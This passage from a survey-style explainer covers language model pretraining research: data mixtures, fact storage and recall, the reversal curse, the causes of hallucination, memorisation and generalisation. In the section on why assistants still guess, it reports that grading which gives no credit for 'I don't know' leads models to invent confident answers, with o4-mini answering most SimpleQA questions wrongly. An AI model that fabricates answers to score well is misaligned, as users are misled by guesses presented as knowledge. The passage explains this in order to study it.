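|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school problems) | +0.4% | −6.3% |
| College Math | −12.5% | +30.1% |
| MATH (competition problems) | −22.6% | +23.2% |
| OlympiadBench | −47.2% | +47.8% |

The last column comes from a second experiment. The researchers trained a classifier to tell code from other text, then used it to find mathematical documents with a similar structure, including explicit steps and indentation. They replaced part of the mathematics with these documents and kept the total share of mathematics the same. Programming scores fell by only about 1%.

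Zhao, Fang and colleagues suggest that earlier studies credited code with benefits that came from mixed text. One of those studies counted web page markup as code, although markup contains a lot of ordinary writing. In the first experiment, removing programs also made room for more mathematics, which could account for much of the improvement, so the result doesn't show that programs damage mathematical ability.

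Code may be more helpful later in training. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared fine-tuning 14 base models on code, on ordinary language and on an equal mixture of the two. Code or the mixture gave the best result on 64% of the ordinary-language tasks and 86% of the mathematics and code-understanding tasks. These models had already learned from a full corpus, so adding code didn't reduce the amount of mathematics in their pretraining data.

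It is also hard to guess which training data will help a model write code. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) varied only 30% of the mixture and found that training on a task's own examples had a detectable effect for 14 of 27 tasks. The kinds of task that were easiest to teach were not necessarily the ones that helped most with code. The paper recommends keeping code itself as the main source for learning to write code.

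### Many languages in one model

When the total number of tokens is fixed, more text in one language also leaves less room for the others, but languages share facts, names and sometimes words. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models on 30 languages, varying the share of English. With a total of 100 billion tokens, the loss on the other languages stayed fairly stable until English reached about 40%, then rose. When the researchers kept 90 billion tokens of the other languages and added English, even a 60% share of English did no harm. The higher loss in the first case therefore came from having less text in the other languages.

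In another test, English stayed at 40 billion tokens while the number of other languages rose from 25 to 400. When these languages had their natural shares of the data, the loss on English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When rare languages were given extra weight, the loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707, possibly because text in these languages is noisier and English gains more from related languages such as German and French.

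In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) measured how much training on one language helps or interferes with learning another. They trained one model on 42 billion tokens of a single language. They then trained another model on an equal mix of that language and a second one, and counted how many tokens it needed to reach the same loss on the first language. If it needed 84 billion, it saw the same 42 billion tokens of the first language, so the second language made no difference. Needing fewer means the second language helped, and needing more means it interfered.

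Closely related languages, such as Spanish and Catalan, helped each other. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. But on average, languages interfered with each other, even when they shared a script, and the interference was stronger when their scripts differed. The researchers measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the others.

The two studies are compatible because they make different comparisons. Longpre and colleagues started from a model trained on one language, while every model in Foroutan and colleagues' test of up to 400 languages was already trained on at least 25 besides English. Longpre and colleagues also found that adding languages hurts larger models less, as one would expect if limited capacity is part of the cause.

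### Why the order matters

The order of training can matter even when the totals are the same, because each update can partly undo earlier ones. Foroutan and colleagues trained some models on English alone for the first quarter of the run before adding other languages. Each time new languages were added, the loss on the earlier ones rose temporarily and then recovered. By the end, the loss on most other languages was about the same regardless of the order. English did better in these runs only because the models had seen more of it.

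An early stage therefore has little lasting effect if training on all the sources continues long enough afterwards. Text at the end has more influence because no later training corrects it, as Xing and colleagues showed with junk posts. This is one reason to save the most carefully selected text for midtraining, and another is that such text is scarce. Olmo 3's 100 billion midtraining tokens would have been less than 2% of the mixture if its developers had spread them over all of pretraining.

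Saving this text also makes mixtures easier to test. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model that was weak at mathematics and code after 1.2 trillion tokens of pretraining. Its developers trained that checkpoint on four different mixtures, for 10 billion tokens each, before choosing one for a 150-billion-token midtraining run. Together, the four trials used about 3% as many tokens as pretraining, and they didn't need a small proxy model, although the amount of repetition could still differ between a short trial and the full run.

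Developers usually keep some general text in the midtraining mixture so that the model retains what it has already learned. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) cites experiments in which using only synthetic data led to more hallucinations and lower scores on knowledge tests. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* compared two ways of adding code to small models. One made code 20% of the mixture from an early stage, and the other switched entirely to code about two-thirds of the way through training. After fine-tuning, the models trained on the mixture had a lower loss on both code and general web text, although they had trained on only about half as much code.

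They had also started on code much earlier, so general text may not explain the whole advantage. In further experiments on timing, a large share of code worked well when it was introduced early, but a smaller share was needed when it was introduced late. Raising the share couldn't make up for a late start. This is evidence against leaving all the training on a subject until the end if the subject differs from web text as much as code does.

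The shares can also change more than once during training. *RegMix-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used the losses of proxy models throughout training, not just at the end, to predict the best mixture for each stage. On a 1-billion-parameter model trained for 25 billion tokens, the changing mixture did better than RegMix's fixed one across 13 tasks, even with a quarter of the compute for proxy models.

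## How does a model come to know a fact, and why does it state false ones?

A model can recite a sentence from its training text and still fail to answer a question about it. Training on "Abraham Lincoln was born in Hodgenville" teaches a model to continue that sentence. To answer "Which city was Lincoln born in?", it has to recall the same fact from a different prompt. This is hard to study using web text, which may contain the question as well as the fact.

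In an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) therefore invented 100,000 people. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, and a biography with one sentence for each of these facts. They trained small GPT-2-style models on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half the people, and tested them on questions about the other half.

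With one biography per person, the models predicted the first token of each fact in the biographies with over 99% accuracy. But they answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. A model with 682 million parameters also failed, even after 1,350 passes over the text. Varying the text worked much better:

| Training text for each person | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One biography, always in the same order | 9.7% |
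| One biography, with its sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, always in the same order | 41% |
| The same six sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a different order | 96.6% |

To find out why, the researchers trained probes to read each fact from the model's internal numbers at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on one biography per person, a probe placed before the first fact identified the employer only about 2% of the time, but a probe placed just before the employer's name was almost always right. The model had linked the employer to the earlier facts, such as the birth date and the university, which are missing from a question that gives only the person's name. When the model had trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probe could identify all six facts almost perfectly before any of them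 had appeared. Because the order of the facts varied, the person's name was the only clue that always came before each one.

Fine-tuning couldn't fix the problem afterwards, but when the researchers mixed questions about half the people into the original training, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. Rewriting the biographies of only some people also helped the model answer questions about the rest. Well-known facts appear on the web in many wordings, so this failure should mostly affect facts found only in a single document or copies of it.

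### How many facts fit in a model?

In a 2024 part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much a model can store. Picking one of 263 equally likely employers takes about 8 bits (log₂ 263). Specifying a person's gender, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer takes 47.6 bits. The place of work adds nothing because the employer determines it. They then used the model's loss on the tokens that state these facts to measure how many of those bits it had stored. A model that gives the right employer a probability of 1 has stored all 8 bits, and one that gives every employer the same probability has stored none.

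When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored up to about 2 bits per parameter. This held for models of many shapes, with 1 million to 500 million parameters, and none stored more than 2.3 bits per parameter. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the maximum was about 1 bit. The facts about ten million people amount to about 516 million bits, including the information about which names exist. A model would therefore need roughly 260 million parameters to store them if each fact appeared 1,000 times, and about twice as many if each appeared 100 times.

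Each mention of a fact counts as one exposure, so a model can be exposed to a common fact thousands of times in a single pass over a large corpus. Models trained on forty differently worded versions of each biography stored nearly as many facts per parameter as models trained on fewer versions, so the extra wordings took up almost no capacity.

By this measure, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which the researchers estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that every fact appears 1,000 times in training and that the training text contains little besides those facts.

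Other text in the training data can greatly reduce how much a model stores. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models stored only a twentieth as much about the people in the useful passages as models trained without junk. Even with 1,000 exposures, they stored less than the models without junk had stored after 100. Putting a special token in front of every useful passage reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The token only made the two kinds of text easy to tell apart, without indicating which was useful. This fits Mohri and colleagues' finding that junk does less harm when the context identifies it. On the web, a domain name such as wikipedia.org at the start of a page could serve the same purpose.

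### The plateau before the facts

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, used similar biographies to follow a 44-million-parameter model's progress during training. They tested the model on each person's facts in wordings it hadn't seen for that person. The model quickly learned how common each answer was, such as the share of people born in Shanghai. Its loss then stayed flat for a long time, at the level of an ideal model that has these statistics but no information about individuals. The model began to learn which facts belonged to whom only after this plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

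During the plateau, the model was developing the parts it needs for recall. In the finished model, recall works roughly like this:

1. Attention in the first layer gathers the parts of a name at the name's last token.
2. The layers after it use the name to look up facts stored in their parameters.
3. Attention in the last layer picks out the fact that the sentence calls for and copies it to the position where the model needs it.

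Before the third step works, the gradient from a badly predicted birthplace spreads over irrelevant words, and little of it reaches the name. To test this explanation, the researchers trained a new model using the attention patterns of one that had already passed the plateau, and the new model had no plateau.

The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others, presumably because the model could learn how to recall facts by training on the frequent people and then apply the same method to everyone. But the model took longer to learn about the rare people. Training on a small group first and then on everyone equally left the model with more knowledge than any fixed set of frequencies the researchers tried.

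Adding facts after training was harder. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on new people, it lost much of what it had learned about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Its attention patterns hardly changed, so the new facts had probably overwritten old ones in the layers that store them. Mixing in some of the old biographies helped the model recover but didn't prevent the initial drop.

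### Common facts and rare ones

Kandpal and colleagues showed in 2023 that models answer a factual question more accurately when more of their training documents mention the fact. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested newer models on 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity, based partly on how often the subject appears in Common Crawl. Harder questions ask when a little-known museum was founded, or ask for a computer scientist's field and one piece of their work.

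Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. This is probably because a few facts are very common and a huge number are very rare, so a larger model has to store many more facts to answer slightly more questions. Even the largest model couldn't reliably answer the questions about researchers with 10 to 50 citations.

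Newer models were no better at these questions than older ones of the same size, although small models have improved quickly on reasoning tests. A better training method can help a model work out an answer, but the model has to store facts such as a museum's founding year. Li also cites a higher estimate of storage capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter, for memorised text in general.

For mixtures of experts, the total parameter count predicted accuracy better than the number of parameters used for each token. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that a mixture with 32 experts stored nearly as much as an ordinary model with the same total, though it used 8.8% of its parameters at a time.

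The link with size is partly built into the test, because Li removed questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong. Models that decline to answer also score lower than their knowledge would allow.

### The reversal curse

Suppose a corpus contains the sentence "The architect of the Port Selwyn lighthouse was Ada Merrow" and never mentions Merrow again. A model trained on it may be able to name the lighthouse's architect but not the building Ada Merrow designed. Berglund and colleagues described this failure in a 2024 paper and named it the reversal curse.

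This failure follows from the direction of training. When the model predicts "Ada Merrow", the lighthouse is in the context, so the update strengthens the link from the lighthouse to the architect. When it predicts "lighthouse", the causal mask hides the architect's name, so no update from this sentence makes the lighthouse more probable after a mention of Merrow. The probability of Merrow given the lighthouse and the probability of the lighthouse given Merrow are related mathematically, but the model computes them separately, and the loss doesn't penalize inconsistency between them. The failure concerns facts stored in the parameters. If the sentence is in the prompt, the model can attend to all of it.

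*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a sentence doesn't always give a fair test. "A robin is a bird" doesn't imply that a bird is a robin. The reverse question must ask for something that follows from the original fact, such as "What did Ada Merrow design?"

Diffusion models are less prone to the problem because they learn by filling in hidden words, and sometimes the lighthouse is hidden while Merrow's name is visible. For ordinary models, the obvious remedy is to train on text that states the fact in both directions, and Allen-Zhu and Li cite studies in which rewriting the training text helped. But reading in both directions doesn't make every fact retrievable, since BERT-style models in Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments couldn't answer questions about most facts longer than one word,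 no matter how varied the text was.

### Four causes of false statements

Researchers call a plausible false statement by a model a hallucination. Such statements have at least four causes, which need different remedies:

| Cause | Example | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| False text | Many web pages repeat the same myth | Better sources, or correction in post-training |
| Rare facts | A private person's birthday appears once or never | Looking the answer up, or declining to answer |
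| Facts the model can't retrieve | The model can continue a biography but not answer a question about it | Training text with more varied wording and order |
| Grading that rewards guessing | An assistant invents a date because "I don't know" scores zero | Penalties for wrong answers |

Asking the same question several times can help to tell the causes of false answers apart. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Answers that change like this suggest the model is guessing. A myth learned from many pages should produce the same wrong answer most of the time. If the model has learned a fact but can't retrieve it, it may still give the right answer when the prompt repeats the beginning of the training sentence that stated the fact. Unlike the other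 causes, grading affects whether the model answers when it is unsure, whatever the reason for its uncertainty.

### Why true text is not enough

Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model should make certain errors even if its training text contains only valid statements. They divide all plausible statements into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors, and define the model's error rate, err, as the total probability it gives to statements in *E*.

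They compare this with a simpler task: deciding whether a given statement is valid. Half the test statements are valid ones, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do this task if we count a statement as accepted when the model gives it a probability above 1 ÷ |*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. If err_iiv is the share of test statements that the model misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then

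err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*| ÷ |*E*| − δ

The term |*V*| ÷ |*E*| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, so it is small when errors far outnumber valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration at a single threshold. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of real text those statements make up.

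The proof is short:

1. Suppose the model wrongly accepts a fraction *f* of the errors. Each has a probability above 1 ÷ |*E*|, so together they have a probability of at least *f*.
2. Suppose it wrongly rejects valid statements that make up a fraction *m* of real text. By the definition of δ, the model must give all the statements it rejects, valid or not, a total probability of at least *m* − δ.
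3. Each rejected valid statement has a probability of at most 1 ÷ |*E*|, so together they account for at most |*V*| ÷ |*E*|. The rest of the probability in step 2 goes to errors.
4. Adding the errors from steps 1 and 3 gives err ≥ *f* + *m* − |*V*| ÷ |*E*| − δ. Since each kind of statement is half the test, *f* + *m* equals 2 × err_iiv.

If a person's birthday isn't in the corpus, nothing in the corpus favors the one right date over the 364 wrong ones, so the model gives each a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects every date. It therefore classifies all the errors correctly but misclassifies all the valid statements, which makes err_iiv 0.5. Since it accepts nothing, δ is zero. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, and the actual rate is 364/365. Both round to 99.7%.

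A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, and the bound allows this because δ can be large. If the real text always gives a date, the model puts all its probability on a sentence that never occurs there, so δ is 1 and the formula no longer guarantees any errors. But next-token training pushes a model away from this solution, because matching the frequencies in the text lowers the loss and keeps δ small.

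### Facts seen only once

To apply the argument to a whole corpus, we need to know how often a question will concern a fact that the corpus doesn't contain. Alan Turing found a way to estimate such a frequency from the sample itself. Suppose a corpus mentions birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. If we removed one mention at random, there would be a 20% chance that the rest of the corpus didn't contain that birthday. The next birthday we see should therefore have about a 20% chance of being new.

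A calibrated model has to guess in those cases, and a guess is almost always wrong. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Their precise result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

err ≥ *s* − 2 ÷ |*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*) ÷ √*N* − δ

where *s* is the share of mentions that are the only one for their fact, |*E*| is the number of wrong answers to each question, and *N* is the total number of mentions. In the example, this gives 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18, less δ. With only a few thousand mentions, the third term is larger than 1 and the formula gives no useful limit.

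The number of facts seen once indicates how many others are missing from the training data, but the model does not necessarily get the facts seen once wrong. The researchers prove that a calibrated model could keep its error rate close to *s* by remembering every fact it saw, even once. Real models probably do worse, since the biography models needed hundreds of exposures to store facts efficiently. False text in the training data would add more errors.

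The result applies only to facts that have no pattern. Spelling has patterns that a model can learn from other words. The capitals of countries don't, but they come up so often that models rarely get them wrong.

### Testing the theory

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) varied the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on lists of film facts such as actor, director and year. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to 50%. The final figure is well below 100%, but the models also became less calibrated, which lowers the minimum rate that the theory predicts. Small transformers fine-tuned on invented biographies followed the same trend.

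The researchers then deliberately made models less calibrated by repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of fine-tuning. In a small T5 model, which uses a separate network to read its input, false statements fell by about 40%. In GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, repetition at the end increased false statements, while repetition at the beginning reduced them by 8% to 10%. The models made these statements without being asked a question. A model can improve on this measure by stating familiar facts more often, which wouldn't help someone who asks about an obscure one.

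Zucchet and colleagues' experiment shows another way real models differ from the theory. Their model began to give confident wrong answers about people it had never seen when it began to learn facts about the others. A calibrated model would have spread its probability over the possible answers according to how common they were. Both kinds of guess are usually wrong, but a confident one is harder to recognise as a guess. The model was still less confident about people it had never seen than about people in its training text, so its probabilities were some help in identifying guesses.

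In *Innovation* (May 2026), Das and Srivastava asked whether a model could avoid false statements by giving up calibration. They define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements that aren't in its training text. If all the training text is true, any probability the model gives to false statements is innovation. They prove that nearly all innovation also goes to false statements, assuming that true statements are rare among all possible ones and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. For example, if at most one unseen statement in 1,000 is true, then with a probability of at least 95%, at least 98% of the model's innovation goes to false statements. Giving up calibration therefore helps only if the model also stops making new statements. Unlike a similar earlier bound, this one doesn't weaken as the corpus grows, so more text alone can't solve the problem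 for a model that keeps making new statements.

The second assumption is strong because it rules out learning anything about new statements from old ones. A model that has learned to add can correctly answer a sum it has never seen, which this theory doesn't cover. The theory also counts a true sentence as false if the source of the training text could never have produced it. Das and Srivastava tested n-gram models trained on customer reviews by having people and language models judge whether each output could be a review. This measured plausibility rather than truth. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on a model's outputs could reduce false statements while still letting the model say new things.

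### Why assistants still guess

These proofs don't show that a finished assistant must state falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues give the counterexample of a program that uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training can teach an assistant to decline in the same way, even if that makes it less calibrated to its training text. An assistant can also search for the answer. No assistant can answer every question correctly, because some have no answer that anyone could find, but it can decline to answer those.

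Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that benchmarks discourage models from admitting uncertainty. Most give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, so guessing always has a higher expected score than "I don't know". In their 2025 paper, they found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

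They propose that each question state the penalty for a wrong answer. For example, a right answer might earn 1 point, a wrong one lose 3, and "I don't know" earn 0. A model that is right with probability *c* can then expect *c* − 3 × (1 − *c*) points from answering, which is positive only when *c* is above 75%. GPT-5-mini did better than o4-mini when the questions included scoring rules of this kind.

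In another experiment, four leading models from 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) each answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether the two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the change. This shows that ordinary grading can penalise a useful safeguard, although it doesn't measure how many of an assistant's errors come from grading. The safeguard can catch guesses that vary, but a model that has learned a myth from its training text will probably give the same wrong answer twice.

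## How does a model cope with inputs it never saw in training?

Most prompts are new to a model, at least as exact strings of tokens, so it has to rely on what it learned from other text. How hard this is depends on how the prompt differs from the training text:

| What is new | Example | What the model can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| The text, but not its kind | Tomorrow's weather report | Vocabulary, grammar and subject |
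| The combination of familiar parts | A type of phrase that has only been the object of a sentence becomes the subject | The parts and the rules for joining them |
| The kind of task | A cipher invented today and explained in the prompt | Perhaps some of the steps |

Validation loss measures how well a model copes with new text of a familiar kind. The amount by which it exceeds the training loss is the generalisation gap. Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data*, derive an upper limit on the expected gap when each token depends on a limited number of earlier ones:

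expected gap ≤ *C* × √(τ × *I* ÷ (2*NT*))

*N* is the number of training sequences and *T* is their length. *I* is the amount of information the trained model contains about those particular sequences, and τ measures how slowly the influence of earlier text fades. *C* depends on the model and grows with the length of the context. If the amount of text quadruples and *I* stays the same, the limit halves.

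A model can get better at predicting new text even as the gap between its loss on that text and its training loss widens. When Kavian and colleagues trained models on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, longer contexts lowered both losses but lowered the training loss more.

### When the answers are in the corpus

Benchmarks are supposed to test a model on new questions, but their questions and answers often end up in the training text. Suppose a model can solve half the questions it has never seen, and has memorised the answers to a fifth of a benchmark. It scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%, which is 10 points higher than it would score without memorisation, and the gain looks just like better reasoning. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) argue in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* that developers can no longer reasonably keep trillions of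 training tokens apart from public benchmarks. They also cite experiments in which reworded benchmark questions in the training text affected scores. Exact-match filters like Marin's miss these reworded questions.

Finding a model's answer in the training corpus doesn't prove that the model memorised it. A model that gives the correct value of 2¹⁰⁰ may have calculated it, even if the corpus contains the same line. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, therefore measure memorisation by compression. They count as memorisation only the bits saved by encoding a passage with the trained model instead of a reference model that represents general knowledge of such text.

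### How much can a model memorise?

To find the most a model can memorise, Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on text with no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens, picked at random from a list of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. The models memorised small datasets completely. With larger datasets, the total amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored at most 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 35,600 sequences.

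Models memorised an average of 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit ones, so doubling the storage increased capacity by only 9%. Both figures are higher than the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured for facts in biographies.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters can memorise 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. At the Chinchilla ratio, it would train on 20 billion tokens. A good model's loss is about 3 bits per token, so the corpus contains roughly 60 billion bits that a model can't predict from general knowledge of the language. The model could memorise at most 6% of them, the equivalent of 1.2 billion tokens. If it trained on as many tokens per parameter as the smallest Llama 3, it could memorise less than 0.1%. These are averages, and a model can still store some passages word for word, especially ones that appear many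 times in the corpus.

Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 64-token passages from FineWeb, where general patterns do help. With little text, the models memorised the passages. A model's predictions of new text got worse as the amount of training text approached its capacity, then improved quickly once the text exceeded it. One explanation is that a model without room for each passage has to store what the passages have in common. With enough text, the models could complete new passages word for word as often as passages from their training set, so even their exact completions came from general patterns.

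This can make it hard to tell whether benchmark questions leaked into a model's training text. A common test is to check whether the model's loss on a passage is unusually low, which suggests the passage was in the training text. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula for the accuracy of this test and checked it on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The formula predicts that, for an average passage, the test does no better than chance on models trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, as most recent models are. Repeated passages are easier to detect, but a question that appeared once may leave no measurable trace.

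### Which comes first, memorising or generalising?

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that small models often generalise without first memorising their training examples, even when they have room for all of them. This suggests that lack of space isn't the only reason models generalise. Song and Ye trained transformers on division with remainders. With the prime number 7, for example, 3 ÷ 5 is 2, because 2 × 5 = 10 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. They trained the models on half of all the possible problems for a larger prime and tested them on the other half.

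A model sometimes gets every training problem right long before it can solve new ones. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. For each model size, Song and Ye measured how long a model took to learn division well enough to solve new problems, and how long it took to memorise the same amount of information in problems with random answers. Models that learned division faster than they memorised generalised without delay, even if they had enough capacity to memorise all the training problems. Both times fell as model size increased, but memorisation time fell more at first, and the delay began near the size at which the two times were equal.

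The delay began in models about 32% smaller than this comparison predicted, so the comparison is only an approximate guide. For larger primes, it correctly predicted that the range of model sizes with a consistent delay would shrink and eventually vanish. It predicted that this would happen at a prime of about 168, but Song and Ye still found a few cases of consistent delay at 173, 181 and 191. Exceeding a model's capacity is therefore one way to make it generalise, but a model can also generalise because it finds the rule before it has memorised the examples. The experiments covered only arithmetic, and nobody has an equally clean way to separate the time a model takes to memorise examples from the time it takes to find the rule in ordinary text.

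### New combinations of familiar parts

More text doesn't help a model with every kind of new input. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, trained small transformers to translate English sentences into logical notation. In training, phrases such as "a cat on a mat" appeared only as objects, as in "Mary saw a cat on a mat." In the test, they were subjects, as in "The pizza in the oven burned." People handle this easily, but the models got almost every test sentence wrong. Adding 60% more sentences of the same kinds made no difference. Adding new kinds of noun phrase did:

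| Added to the training sentences (each row keeps the earlier additions) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only more sentences of the original kinds | 1.7% |
| Phrases like "a dog eating a bone", as subjects | 6.2% |
| The same phrases as objects too | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Clauses like "that walked" | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

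If many kinds of phrase appear as both subject and object, this is evidence that they all belong to one category. A model that learns this category can put "a cat on a mat" wherever the other phrases go. Verb tenses don't provide this evidence about noun phrases, and the small rise in the verb-tense row is well within the variation between runs.

Earlier researchers had concluded that transformers handle new structures less well than new words. Moisio and colleagues argue that this gap came from the datasets, which contained hundreds of nouns but only a few kinds of noun phrase. They tested this with 120 versions of an artificial command language in which words and structures were about equally varied. The models scored 0% to 3% on new uses of both words and structures when the training data had little variety, and 60% to 90% when it had more.

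Adding variety to a fixed amount of training text can make a model less accurate. With 90 additional verbs in training, the models used the verb "jump" correctly in new commands 93% of the time. Adding 90 kinds of verb phrase as well lowered this to 76%, because the models saw each kind less often. Variety helps when it is in the same category as the new input, which in this case is verbs.

### Learning a task from examples in the prompt

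When a model picks up a task from its prompt (in-context learning), it might only be recognising one from its training text. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, using tasks simple enough that the model's answers could be compared with the best possible ones.

Each task was a hidden rule, a list of eight weights. An example consisted of eight random numbers and their weighted sum, plus some noise. With only two weights, 2 and −1, the numbers 3 and 4 would give about 2. The model saw up to 16 examples of one rule and had to predict the sum each time. There are two good ways to do this:

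1. Compare the examples with a memorised list of the training rules. The model averages the rules' predictions, weighting each rule in proportion to e^(−*S* ÷ 2σ²), where *S* is the rule's total squared error on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise.
2. Estimate the weights from the examples directly, using a standard statistical method called ridge regression, which works for any rule.

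A memorised list of the training rules gives the lowest possible training loss, but it fails on a rule that isn't in it. Models trained on up to 64 rules behaved as if they had such a list, and did badly on new rules. With more rules, their predictions moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, training on more examples of the same rules made the models rely more on the list. Above it, more examples made them better at new rules, although their training loss stayed higher than the list would have given.

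The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of weights doubled, from 8 to 16 and then to 32. The number of rules needed to cover all the possibilities grows exponentially, so the models were not simply covering them all. Among the smaller models, those with more capacity needed more rules before they switched, as expected if they had more room for a list.

The training rules also have to differ enough from one another. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) treated each rule as a direction in a ten-dimensional space. They trained models only on rules within a certain angle of a reference direction, then tested them on rules in all directions. When the angle was less than about 120°, the models were accurate only on rules like those in training. Above that angle, they were equally accurate on all rules, including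 those almost opposite the reference direction. With noisy examples, the change came at about 135°.

In ten dimensions, 94% of all directions lie within 120° of any given one, so the models had trained on most of the space before they could handle the rest. This makes the result less dramatic than the angle suggests. Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of rules along with the angle. With few rules, the models solved only the rules they had trained on. With many similar rules, they could also solve new rules similar to those. They could solve the remaining rules only after training on many varied ones.

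*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, 2026) shows that a transformer trained on varied rules can learn new rules that combine them, even in regions that training never covered, but can't learn rules beyond those combinations. For example, if every training rule gave the third number a weight of zero, no set of examples in the prompt would teach the model to use that number. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that models also shift from memorising to generalising in other artificial tasks, including one about drawing balls from urns.

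Language is much harder to analyse this way. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a web corpus into tasks, let alone count them. Their results support training on varied text but don't show how much variety is enough.

A related task in training can matter more than the number of tasks. In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sets of integer tasks, then fine-tuned them on twenty examples of a new one, finding the number before a given number. Models first trained on eight tasks, including finding the number *after* a given number, scored 72%. Without that related task, they scored 17%, and models that started from random parameters scored zero. Models first trained on sixteen tasks scored only 21%, partly because they had less training on each task. None of the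 models first trained on eight tasks learned to sort lists from twenty examples.

### Tracing an answer back to documents

In these experiments, the researchers knew exactly what the models had trained on. With a web corpus, they have to work backwards from a model's answer to the documents that made it more likely. The direct method is to remove a document, train the model again and compare the probability of the answer, but this would take a full training run for every document. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining:

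change in the answer's log-probability ≈ *g*(answer) · *H*⁻¹ · *g*(document)

The two *g*'s are the gradients of the loss on the answer and on the document. As in Ren's digit experiment, training on one helps with the other if the two gradients point in similar directions. *H* describes how the gradients change as the parameters change. For a model with 7 billion parameters, *H* would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. According to Ruis and colleagues, Grosse and colleagues (2023) made this approximation practical for models with up to 50 billion parameters. Grosse and colleagues found that larger models draw on documents with a more abstract connection to the answer, while smaller ones depend more on similar wording.

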